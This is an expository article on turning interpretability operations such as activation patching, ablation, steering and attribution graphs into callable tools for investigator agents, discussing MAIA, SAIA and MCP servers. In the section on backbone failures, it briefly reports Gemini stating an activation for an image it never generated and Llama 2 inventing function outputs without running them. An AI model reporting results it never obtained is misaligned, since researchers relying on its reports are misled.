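# Interpretability tasks as callable tools for AI agents that investigate other models

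## What it means to package an interpretability task as a tool

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. For example, a researcher may want to know which parts of a language model make it continue "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out, the researcher records numbers from inside the network, compares them across prompts, and overwrites some of them to see whether the answer changes. Most studies combine a small set of such operations, and researchers can perform each one in a few lines of code using existing libraries.

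Language models can now carry out some of these studies. An *investigator agent* is a language model that works over many steps to find out how or why another model, the *target model*, behaves as it does. A language model produces only text, so the agent needs *tools* to act on the target model. A tool is a function with a name, a description and typed arguments that a language model can ask an outside program to run. Packaging an interpretability task as a tool means writing such a function for one of the recurring operations, or *task primitives*. A *white-box tool* reads or changes the target model's internals, while a *black-box tool* uses only its inputs and outputs.

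### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to each vector, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. The numbers that any component computes for a given input are its *activations*.

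Two kinds of component supply the updates. An *attention head* moves information between tokens: for each position it computes a weight for every earlier position, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors found there in proportion to those weights. A *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP, also called a feed-forward network) processes each token's vector separately, and its individual units are the neurons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update at layer $l$ in two steps:

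$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \sum_h h_{\text{attn}}^{l,h}, \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h_{\text{mlp}}^{l}$$

Here $x^l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and $h_{\text{attn}}^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$. The equations omit the normalisation steps that rescale the vector between components. After the last layer, an *unembedding matrix* $W_U$ converts the vector into one score, or *logit*, per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because every layer adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum with one term for each component, and several of the methods below depend on this.

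Single neurons make poor units of explanation, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns. The usual account is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and store them as overlapping directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, separately trained network that tries to pull the directions apart. It encodes an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

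$$a = \sigma(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = a W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises many active entries in $a$. Each row $f_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a *feature*, a direction in activation space, and $a_j$ measures how strongly that feature is present in the current input. According to Zhang and colleagues, there are typically 16 to 128 times as many features as entries in the original vector. One feature might respond to text about food, another to the end of a plural subject.

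A *transcoder* has the same structure but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups SAEs and transcoders as replacement networks, whose features serve as a proxy for the model. The proxy is imperfect because the features miss whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild, and small errors can accumulate when the rebuilt activations pass through later layers.

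### Locate and compare

Interpretability tasks fall roughly under five verbs: locate, compare, attribute, trace and intervene. We group them this way for convenience, borrowing some of the verbs from data visualisation research, because the field has no agreed standard. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, divide the methods into six ways of localising and three ways of steering, and they list replacing an activation twice, once for diagnosis and once for control.

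To *locate* is to find where something appears, either in the data or in the network. For an SAE feature the standard operation is a list of *top-activating examples*. The researcher runs a large body of text $D$ through the model, records the feature's activation on each passage, and keeps the $k$ passages with the highest values:

$$\operatorname*{arg\,topk}_{x \in D} \; a_j(x)$$

If all the passages mention bridges, "bridges" is a reasonable first guess at what the feature represents. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library for tracing computations, describes a fuller version that sorts the activations into quantiles and samples passages from each. Passages with weaker activations can show that a feature responds to more than what appears in its strongest examples.

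The *logit lens* locates information by depth. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the final normalisation (LN) and the unembedding matrix as though no layers remained:

$$p^{l} = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LN}(x^{l})\, W_U\big)$$

For the last token of "The Colosseum is in", the logit lens lists the highest-scoring next tokens at every layer, which shows the researcher where "Rome" first comes near the top. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Wendler and colleagues used the method on multilingual models and found English tokens in the middle layers even when the input and output were in other languages. The lens assumes that an intermediate vector uses the same coordinates as the final one. This often holds for the residual stream but is a less safe assumption for vectors inside an attention or MLP block.

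To *compare* two states, the simplest method is to subtract their averages. Given a set of prompts $D^{+}$ that produce some behaviour and a set $D^{-}$ that produce its opposite, the researcher computes

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{i \in D^{+}} x_i^{l} \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{j \in D^{-}} x_j^{l}$$

The result is a direction from one kind of state to the other. The same subtraction works on SAE activations, where it ranks features by how much they differ between the two sets. The direction $v$ includes every difference between the sets, even unintended ones. If the honest answers in a study happen to be longer than the dishonest ones, the "honesty" direction will partly represent length.

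### Attribute and trace

To *attribute* an output is to divide it among the components that produced it. *Direct logit attribution* does this by using the fact that the final residual stream is a sum. Let $w_{\text{Rome}}$ and $w_{\text{Paris}}$ be the columns of $W_U$ for the two tokens, and let $c$ run over the token embedding and all heads and MLPs. The difference between the two logits then splits into one term per component:

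$$\text{logit}(\text{Rome}) - \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) = \sum_c h_c \cdot (w_{\text{Rome}} - w_{\text{Paris}})$$

To keep the sum exact, researchers treat the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling and set aside any constant terms. Suppose the difference is 3. The method might assign 1.6 to one attention head, 0.9 to one MLP and −0.5 to a head that pushes towards "Paris", which leaves 1.0 for everything else. The attribution covers only what a component writes directly into the output, so an early head can score close to zero even if all later components depend on information it supplies.

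To *trace* a computation is to recover those indirect routes. An *attribution graph* does so for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder features at every layer and the likely output tokens, and its edges are the direct effects of one node on another. Hanna and colleagues explain how to calculate the edges exactly. The researcher freezes the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they took on the prompt. With the nonlinear steps fixed, the input $z_t$ to any feature $t$ (its value before its own activation function) becomes a linear function of everything that came before:

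$$z_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The edge weight $A_{s \to t}$ is the share of $z_t$ that comes from node $s$. One backward pass gives all the edges into a target node, and repeating the pass for each target fills in the graph. Earlier work switched off active features one at a time, which takes a separate run of the model for each feature. The raw graph is too dense to read, so the software prunes nodes and edges with little influence.

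Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph cannot show why the head attended to "Colosseum", only that information moved from there to the last token. *Error nodes* stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct, and if much of the influence starts from them, the graph may omit the mechanism that matters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, which announced the library, presents the graphs as a partial view of a model's steps and pairs them with a way to test hypotheses by changing feature values.

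### Intervene

The operations so far don't change the target model's computation. *Intervening* means changing an activation and measuring the effect on the output. Interventions give much stronger causal evidence than a logit lens or a list of top examples, but they take more compute because each component tested usually needs its own run of the model.

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with prompts about landmarks. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on an altered prompt, "The Louvre is in", and replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its saved value from the clean run. The researcher checks how far this moves the output from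 "Paris" towards "Rome", then repeats this for the other heads.

A convenient measure is the *logit difference*, here $LD = \text{logit}(\text{Rome}) - \text{logit}(\text{Paris})$. With invented numbers, let it be 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the altered prompt and 2 on the altered prompt after patching. The recovered share is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{altered}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{altered}}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.75$$

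The patch closed three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 would mean that the patch made no difference, and a score of 1 would mean that it fully restored the clean result. Scores can also fall below 0 or exceed 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes of a similar score. A patched difference of 4 would give 1.25, and one of −2 would give −0.25, which would indicate that the head pushes the output away from the clean result.

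The result depends on the metric. If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only possible tokens, the three logit differences would correspond to probabilities for "Rome" of 0.953, 0.269 and 0.881, and the same patch would recover 0.895 of the gap in probability. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses logits for its patching scores because they vary more smoothly than probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, in part because it can detect components with a negative effect.

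Clean-to-altered patching tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, so a recovered share of 0.75 does not mean that the head is "75% responsible" for the answer. Altered-to-clean patching tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can identify different components. If component C responds only when A and B are both intact, restoring just one of them has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so clean-to-altered patching finds only C. Altered-to-clean patching finds all three. If either A or B is enough for C, clean-to-altered patching finds all three and altered-to-clean patching finds only C.

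The pair of prompts also determines what the experiment can find. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre identifies components that deal with the landmark, while swapping the English prompt for an Italian one identifies components that track the language and may miss those involved in factual recall.

*Ablation* needs no second prompt. It overwrites an activation $o$ with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and records the change in some output measure $F$:

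$$\Delta F = F(o \leftarrow \tilde{o}) - F(o), \qquad \tilde{o} \in \{0,\ \text{mean}(o)\}$$

Zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, so replacing the activation with its average is slightly more principled. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because some models contain backup heads that become active when the main head fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating the main head would have shown only about 30% of its normal contribution.

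*Steering* adds a direction to the residual stream while the model generates text:

$$x^{l} \leftarrow x^{l} + \alpha v$$

The direction $v$ may be a difference of means or an SAE feature, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If adding a supposed "honesty" direction makes the model's answers more honest, the researcher has some evidence that the label is correct. Finding the right $\alpha$ usually takes trial and error, and a direction that overlaps with other concepts will shift those too.

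### From operation to tool call

Each of these operations is a computation on large arrays of numbers, which an investigator agent cannot perform by writing text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a solution in which the model writes a structured request, ordinary software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same loop. For an interpretability tool, this loop runs as follows.

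1. The developer sends the agent its assignment along with a definition of each tool. A definition has a name, a description in plain language, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types (a string, an integer, a list).
2. The agent writes a request that names one tool and gives a value for each argument.
3. A program outside the agent checks the request and runs the function on the target model.
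4. The program turns the result into text and adds it to the agent's *context*, the text that the agent receives as input for its next step.
5. The agent continues from the longer context, either with another request or with a conclusion.

When a call fails, the program can return the reason as text, for example that the agent asked for layer 40 of a model with 32 layers. The agent can then correct the argument and try again.

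An invented definition for a patching tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "patch_attention_heads",
  "description": "Copies the output of each attention head, one at a time, from the clean prompt into the altered prompt at the last token. Returns the ten heads that recover the largest share of the logit difference.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "clean_prompt":   {"type": "string"},
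      "altered_prompt": {"type": "string"},
      "correct_token":  {"type": "string"},
      "wrong_token":    {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["clean_prompt", "altered_prompt",
                 "correct_token", "wrong_token"]
  }
}
```

An agent might call the tool with the two landmark prompts and the tokens "Rome" and "Paris" and get back ten lines such as "layer 7, head 2: 0.75".

The agent fills in four arguments. The designer has already settled the rest:

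- Which components: the tool patches attention heads singly and at the last token. An agent that relies on it will not learn that an MLP did the work, that the decisive step happened at the word "Colosseum", or that two heads matter only in combination.
- Which baseline: the inserted values come from the clean prompt, so the tool tests sufficiency and can miss parts that are necessary but insufficient on their own.
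- Which metric: the score compares two tokens. If a patch makes the model answer "Italy", the tool may report a middling number and give no hint of the new answer.
- How many results: the list stops at ten and runs from the top down, so a head with a share of −0.6 never appears, even though the logit difference is a good measure for finding such heads.

A designer could turn any of these into an argument, but the description would be longer and the agent would have more ways to make a bad call. Some choices still have to be fixed in advance. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream alone contains more than 2.6 million values. No agent can usefully read that many as text, so someone has to decide which few to return.

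Published tools contain choices of this kind. One function in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) returns an attention head's weights for a given position. It drops the weight on the marker at the start of the text and rescales the others, because heads often place a lot of attention there regardless of the text. The remaining pattern is easier to interpret, but an agent using the function cannot see how much weight the head gave to the marker. By default, the library by Hanna and colleagues builds its graphs from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. A user can change that setting if the tool wrapped around the library exposes it.

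The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a program offer tools to a language-model agent. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The program, called a server, publishes each tool's name, description and input schema, runs the agent's calls and returns the results, so many different agents can use the same patching tool.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol keeps no session between calls, so an operation that reuses activations from an earlier run needs a way to refer to them. The Model Context Protocol specification suggests that the server store such data and return a *handle*, a short identifier that the agent passes back in later calls. An interpretability server could save the activations from the Colosseum run under a handle and let its patching tool accept that handle as an argument, so that the arrays never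 enter the agent's context.

### Three forms of access

A developer can give an agent the same primitives with more or less freedom to combine them. The most restricted form is a set of *fixed function calls*, as in the patching example. The agent of Haklay and colleagues works this way. At each step it names functions and arguments, and an external system executes them and returns the outputs for analysis. The designer can test each function once and rely on it afterwards, and two agents with the same functions run strictly comparable experiments. Fixed calls are a drawback when an experiment needs many small steps. If a tool patches one head per call, a sweep over a model with 12 layers of 12 heads takes 144 calls, and every result goes into the context.

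In the second form, the agent writes *code that composes library functions*. MAIA, an agent that investigates vision models, uses Python functions this way. For language models, the circuit-tracer library provides similar building blocks. One function takes a model and a prompt and returns an attribution graph. Another takes a list of interventions, each specifying a layer, a position, a feature number and a new value, and returns the changed logits and activations. An agent could write a single program that builds a graph, selects the twenty most influential features, sets each to zero in turn, and prints only those whose removal changes the answer. The intermediate results stay in the program's memory. The agent now decides which components to test and how many results to print, but the library still determines how to calculate an edge or apply an intervention.

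A *free notebook* removes that last constraint. The agent has a running Python session with the target model loaded, variables that persist between steps, and permission to use any library or write a method from scratch. It can patch at a position that depends on the sentence's grammar, or invent a metric that counts "Italy" as a correct answer. It must also do the work that a tool's designer would have done. If its code patches one token too far to the left, the program still runs and returns a number between 0 and 1, with no error message to alert the agent.

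## MAIA: interpretability operations as Python functions

In *FIND* (2023), Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues at MIT introduced the Automated Interpretability Agent (AIA), a language model that investigated hidden functions. Its only tool ran a function on inputs the agent chose and returned the outputs. In 2024 the same group introduced the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA), which could combine interpretability operations from a small library in Python.

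### The agent before MAIA

FIND is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions for an agent to explain. Some do arithmetic, some rearrange strings, and some imitate components of a neural network. An "entity" function, for example, scores a word from 0 to 1 by how strongly it is associated with a hidden concept. The AIA's only command was `PYTHON(function.py input)`, which accepted several inputs at once.

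In one published run the hidden concept was road transport. The agent, based on GPT-4, first tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. It then tried other vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98 and "motorcycle" 0.95, while "boat" and "helicopter" scored close to zero. The agent concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles.

The run went well partly because one of the first six words was a vehicle. Schwettmann and colleagues found that agents tend to begin with simple words like these, which reveal nothing if the hidden concept is The New York Times or arachnids. To score a description, they had a second model use it to pick the matching input from three candidates. GPT-4's descriptions of entity functions led to the right choice 56% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

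When the agent started with ten example inputs, two of them related to the concept, GPT-4's success rate rose to 89% and GPT-3.5's rose from 39% to 88%. GPT-4 also scored 89% when it described the examples without running any experiments, so the examples account for the gain on entity functions. Experiments mattered more for functions that map one fact to another, such as a country to its capital. On these, GPT-4 scored 74% from examples alone, 78% from experiments alone and 92% with both.

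The examples came from a list that people had written for each function, so they revealed part of the answer. For a real neuron, someone has to search a dataset for such examples. Schwettmann and colleagues suggested making this search one of several tools for future agents. Without it, their best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

### The functions

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. MAIA investigates vision models, usually one neuron at a time. The system prompt contains documentation for the whole library, including sample code, and a user prompt states the question. At each step, the agent writes a Python function called `run_experiment`. An interpreter runs the code and returns the resulting images and numbers to the agent.

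The library has two classes. `System` holds the target model and the chosen neuron, and `Tools` holds the operations.

| Function | Arguments | Returns | Task primitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| `system.neuron` | a list of images | the neuron's highest activation on each image, and a copy of the image that highlights the responsible region | locate (within an image) |
| `tools.dataset_exemplars` | the `System` object | the 15 ImageNet images with the highest activations, highlighted in the same way, and their values | locate (within a dataset) |
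| `tools.text2image` | a list of text prompts | one synthetic image per prompt | supplies inputs for compare |
| `tools.edit_images` | a list of prompts for original images and a list of editing instructions | each original image followed by its edited version, with the matching prompts | intervene (on the input), compare |
| `tools.describe_images` | images and their titles | a text description of the highlighted region in each image | none: converts results to text |
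| `tools.summarize_images` | a list of images | a text summary of what the images have in common | compare |
| `tools.log_experiment` | activations, images, titles and notes | nothing, but it saves the results for later steps | none: keeps records |

Four functions call other pretrained models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates the images, InstructPix2Pix edits them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4V writes the descriptions and summaries. Rott Shaham and colleagues added this copy, which has no access to the earlier experiments, to limit confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new results as support for an existing hypothesis.

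`system.neuron` is a white-box tool because it reads an internal activation, but no function in the library changes activations. MAIA changes the input image instead. If replacing a dog with a lion lowers the activation, this shows that the neuron depends on something about the dog, but not which earlier neurons detected the dog or what later layers do with the result. The library has no function for attributing an output to components or tracing a path between them.

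The exemplar function returns only the 15 images that activate the neuron most strongly. To find a concept that activates it less strongly, MAIA may have to propose the concept without having seen an example, then generate images of it.

### One neuron, step by step

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article from the group's own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, describes an investigation of a single neuron. MAIA started with `dataset_exemplars`, which returned images of people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. The agent hypothesized that the neuron might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties. The images could not show which hypothesis was right because all three features tend to appear in the same photographs.

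MAIA then generated and edited images to test each hypothesis separately. The following code is invented, but it follows the format in MAIA's documentation:

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    prompts = ["a portrait of a man in a plain shirt"] * 2
    edits = ["replace the shirt collar with a bow tie",
             "change the man's expression to a smile"]
    images, titles = tools.edit_images(prompts, edits)
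    activations, maps = system.neuron(images)
    notes = tools.describe_images(maps, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, maps, titles, notes)
```

The program generates two portraits and an edited version of each, then measures the neuron's activation on all four images. If adding a bow tie raises the activation and adding a smile does not, this suggests that the neuron responds to neckties rather than facial expressions. In the actual investigation, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face did increase the activation. Rott Shaham and colleagues also show MAIA testing a bow tie on a pet and on a child, which separates the tie's effect from the wearer's. MAIA could therefore narrow the neuron's label from formally dressed people, the scene the exemplars share, to neckties.

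Each comparison depends on the editing model changing only the intended feature. If it also changes the chin or the lighting when it edits the tie, the difference in activation can't be attributed to the tie alone.

### How well the labels predicted behaviour

Real neurons come without a correct label, so Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether each label predicted activations on new images. They sampled 100 neurons from each of three models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels; and the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their main baseline was MILAN, the same group's earlier captioning model, which labels a neuron from its exemplars without running experiments. Eight interpretability researchers also labelled a quarter of the neurons, using MAIA's prompt and functions.

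For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. A separate GPT-4 instance then saw the pooled prompts from all the methods and picked the seven that fit each label best and the seven that fit it worst. The researchers generated images from these prompts and measured the neuron's activation on them. If a label is good, the neuron should activate strongly on the images from the best-fitting prompts and weakly on those from the worst-fitting ones.

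The table gives the average activation on matching images, then on unrelated images, with the difference in brackets.

| Target model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99, 1.42 (1.57) | 3.37, 1.14 (2.23) | 3.50, 1.33 (2.17) | 4.15, 1.34 (2.81) |
| DINO | 1.03, −0.32 (1.35) | 0.44, −0.20 (0.64) | 1.93, −0.22 (2.15) | 1.97, −0.23 (2.20) |
| CLIP | 2.79, 1.74 (1.05) | 3.36, 1.55 (1.81) | 3.41, 1.75 (1.66) | 3.29, 1.89 (1.40) |

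We calculated the differences ourselves. For MAIA's unrelated images on DINO, the paper reports an average of 0.54, but its results by layer average −0.22, so we use −0.22.

MAIA beat MILAN on all three models. It did less well against CLIP-Dissect, another automatic labelling method that runs no experiments. MAIA's labels produced slightly higher activations on matching images, but CLIP-Dissect had the larger difference between matching and non-matching images on ResNet-152 and CLIP. MAIA had a clear advantage over both baselines only on DINO. The experts did better than MAIA on ResNet-152, about equally well on DINO and worse on CLIP, although their averages cover fewer neurons.

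Averages also hide how the results vary with layer depth. In CLIP's first block of layers, MAIA's labels gave 2.10 on matching images and 2.07 on unrelated ones, so they predicted almost nothing. The experts' labels gave 1.65 and 2.15, which is worse than no prediction. Neurons in early layers often respond to edges and textures, and a short phrase about visible objects may describe them poorly, whether MAIA or an expert writes it.

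In another test, people read a label and chose which of four sets of images activated the neuron most. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With MAIA's labels, people were right 79% of the time for ResNet-152, 65% for CLIP and 67% for DINO. MILAN's labels gave 66%, 57% and 48%, and the experts' labels gave 85%, 70% and 81%. The experts' labels did best on every model, most clearly on DINO, where they had matched MAIA's in the automated test.

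To check labels against a known answer, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons from an object detector and a program that outlines the detected object. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Crowdworkers saw the true label and two candidates, and picked the candidate closer to the true label. They preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's in 73% of trials, MAIA's to the experts' in 53%, and the experts' to MILAN's in 83%. The detector handles only concepts with simple names, so this test leaves out the early-layer patterns on which MAIA did worst.

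### Spurious features and bias

MAIA can use the same functions to answer a different question if the user prompt changes. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 classifier on images of four dog breeds in which each breed usually appeared against one background. The test images had different pairings, so a classifier that relied on a background such as sand or snow would make mistakes. The researchers chose 50 informative neurons from the final layer and asked MAIA to classify each as selective for one breed or as spurious.

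MAIA kept 22 neurons. A simple classifier trained on those neurons, using the same biased data, reached 83.7% accuracy on the test images. The original model reached 73.1%, and a statistical method that also selected 22 neurons reached 75.7%. Training on a small balanced dataset, where breed and background were unrelated, gave 86.5% with 22 neurons. MAIA came within 2.8 percentage points of that without any balanced data, although its prompt listed the five environments in the dataset and defined what would count as spurious.

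In the most informative comparison, GPT-4V captioned the exemplars of the same 50 neurons without running experiments, and the researchers kept the 23 neurons whose captions mentioned dogs rather than backgrounds. Accuracy with those neurons was only 69.0%. The biased exemplars showed each dog with its usual background, so a caption was unlikely to reveal which of the two a neuron responded to. MAIA could test this by changing the background, for example by putting a corgi in the snow and then in the desert.

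To look for bias, Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA one of ResNet-152's output classes instead of a neuron and asked it to find images that the classifier handled badly. MIT CSAIL reports that black labradors were likely to be misclassified. The researchers describe this experiment as exploratory. MAIA found broad categories of failure, but they did not measure how many of the reported biases were real or how many it missed.

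### Removing and swapping tools

Rott Shaham and colleagues repeated the neuron-labelling test with parts of the library removed. One version had only the dataset exemplars and another had only generated images. Both still worked, but neither matched the average accuracy of the full set. In a third version DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator, replaced Stable Diffusion. The numerical results cover the quarter of neurons that the experts also labelled. These are the differences between matching and unrelated images:

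| Image source | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet exemplars | 1.99 | 1.85 | 0.44 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.23 | 2.21 | 1.87 |
| DALL-E 3 | 3.11 | 2.15 | 2.44 |

The published table lists only the image source, so it is unclear whether the two generator versions also had exemplars. In the table's results, generated images helped much more for CLIP than for the other models. DALL-E 3 brought large gains on ResNet-152 and CLIP but none on DINO.

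Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that the quality of the tools limits MAIA more than its ability to use them. The ResNet-152 and CLIP results support this, since the agent improved when only its image generator changed. The DINO result does not support it, and the experiment never varied the agent's own model.

### Failures of tools, models and procedures

Some of MAIA's errors come from its image tools. InstructPix2Pix sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture. Stable Diffusion struggled with requests such as a flagpole without a flag, and it attached attributes to the wrong objects. MAIA could then draw a false conclusion from a sensible experiment. To reduce these errors, the documentation for `edit_images` includes instructions to request replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie, instead of removals.

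Other errors come from the *backbone*, the model that writes the code and interprets the results, and better image tools would not correct them. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried the same library with LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were free to use at the time. Both models often described the returned images instead of updating their hypotheses. They also copied sample code from the documentation, including its prompt "a dog standing on the grass". Gemini once reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that it had never generated. Schwettmann and colleagues had earlier seen a similar fault in Llama 2, which often invented a function's output without running the function.

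Confirmation bias is harder to attribute to one component. When a generated image activated a neuron more than the exemplars did, MAIA sometimes stopped there and wrote a label that fitted only that image. In one case, a single underwater image led to an overly specific description. The backbone made the decision to stop, but the prompt may have encouraged it. MAIA's instructions are to update hypotheses only when activations are higher than in previous experiments. An agent that follows this rule will give a lot of weight to one image with the highest activation so far and too little to a failed prediction, which usually produces a low activation.

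A later study by members of the same group tests how much the procedure matters. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built SAIA, which looks for visual attributes that a model relies on to recognise an object. Its functions are close to MAIA's. The main addition is a check after the agent reaches a conclusion:

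1. A separate language model writes prompts for two sets of images. Both contain the target object, but only one contains the attribute that the agent has named.
2. An image generator produces the pictures, and the target model scores them.
3. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, the agent receives the images and scores and begins another round of experiments.

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. The check showed that pictures of children playing with the bears scored highest, so the agent revised its explanation. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, out of a maximum of ten.

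Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the procedure by comparing SAIA with a MAIA-style agent that had the same tools and backbone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but no check. They used 130 models with a deliberately added attribute dependency, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. SAIA's explanations predicted the models' scores better than the MAIA-style agent's did. SAIA's explanations also beat the best of ten independent runs without the check, so the gain did not come just from extra attempts.

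That measure favours SAIA to some extent, because the agent revises its answers against a very similar score. When GPT-4 instead compared the explanations with the true dependency, SAIA still had a modest advantage for models with a strong dependency. GPT-4 preferred it to each baseline in roughly 60% of these cases.

The difference was larger for models that relied on two attributes. Li and colleagues built five models that required both, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach, and five in which either was enough. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the first five but only one of the second five. The MAIA-style agent did not identify both in any of the ten. Five models of each kind are too few for the exact rates to mean much, but SAIA may have done worse on the second five because, once an agent has found that wooden benches score highly, its prediction mostly holds and it has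 no reason to check whether beaches also raise the score.

SAIA still depends on its image generator, particularly for rare concepts. It also did worse on dependencies that contradict common associations, such as an apron detector that responds only when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues suggest that the backbone model's priors may limit the hypotheses it generates, and the check can only test explanations the agent proposes.

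*AnyBottle* (2026) adapts MAIA's functions for other backbones, namely vision-language models that run locally with a limited context. Its prompt includes only a few lines of documentation, a recommendation to use one to three prompts or edits per experiment, and an instruction to conclude after 25 rounds. The MIT group's later agent for language-model circuits, which Haklay and colleagues evaluate, uses fixed function calls instead of composed code.

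## Tool servers and workflow systems: the same tasks at different sizes

MAIA's functions work on images and are part of one group's research code. In 2025 and 2026, developers published interpretability functions for language models as general software that other people's agents can call. These packages offer many of the same basic tasks but differ in how much work a single call does. A NeuronScope call performs one operation or a short loop of operations. An mlxterp workflow runs a fixed series of experiments. InterpAgent and KnowThyself pass a whole assignment to a specialised sub-agent.

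### Single operations

NeuronScope is an MCP server with four tools. It wraps TransformerLens, a Python library that loads a language model and lets researchers record or change its activations. A second server, openinterp-mcp, relies on *probes*, small classifiers that read a property from activations. Its developer, OpenInterp, listed seven tools for version 0.1.0, which PyPI's *recent updates for openinterp-mcp* (2026) dates to 10 May 2026.

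| Server | Tool | Main arguments | Returns | Task primitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronScope | `trace` | model, prompt, number of results | the predicted token, the top heads with their logit attributions, the top neurons with their activations | attribute (heads), locate (neurons) |
| NeuronScope | `activations` | model, prompt | mean, spread, extremes and position of the maximum for each layer's residual stream, MLP neurons and attention pattern | locate |
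| NeuronScope | `patch` | model, prompt, layer, component | the predicted token and top logit before and after zeroing the component | intervene |
| NeuronScope | `circuit` | model, prompt, number of components to test | heads and neurons, each with the drop in the logit when the tool removes it, and a note on the method | attribute, intervene |
| openinterp-mcp | `capture_acts` | prompt, layers, positions | activations at those places | none: supplies data to other tools |
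| openinterp-mcp | `probe_eval` | a probe, captured activations | a score for each sample and an overall accuracy measure (AUROC) | locate |
| openinterp-mcp | `steer` | direction, layer, strength | the steered output and a normalised size for the change | intervene |
| openinterp-mcp | `sae_lookup` | an activation | the strongest SAE features, with descriptions | locate |
| openinterp-mcp | `causality_protocol` | a target such as `L20_pre_tool` | the outcome of three checks | intervene, compare |
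| openinterp-mcp | `publish` | an experiment's result | an entry in a public archive | none: shares results |
| openinterp-mcp | `judge_reproduce` | a published claim | the outcome of a second agent's attempt to reproduce it | none: checks results |

AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing. In openinterp-mcp, the researcher loads the target model on a rented machine and gives the agent the machine's web address. Captured activations stay on that machine, and the agent refers to them in later calls by a name such as `last_capture`. The Model Context Protocol specification suggests using such names, or handles, for large data.

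`causality_protocol` does more than the other tools. It compares a direction with random features, normalises the effect using control tokens, and repeats the steering at several strengths. A later version of OpenInterp's documentation lists the possible verdicts: causal, weak-causal, two kinds of "epiphenomenal" (roughly, present but without a real effect on the behaviour) and undetermined. That version describes eight tools, including three new ones that connect to the machine, check its state and list the probes. `publish` and the judge have become ordinary Python modules because they take minutes to run.

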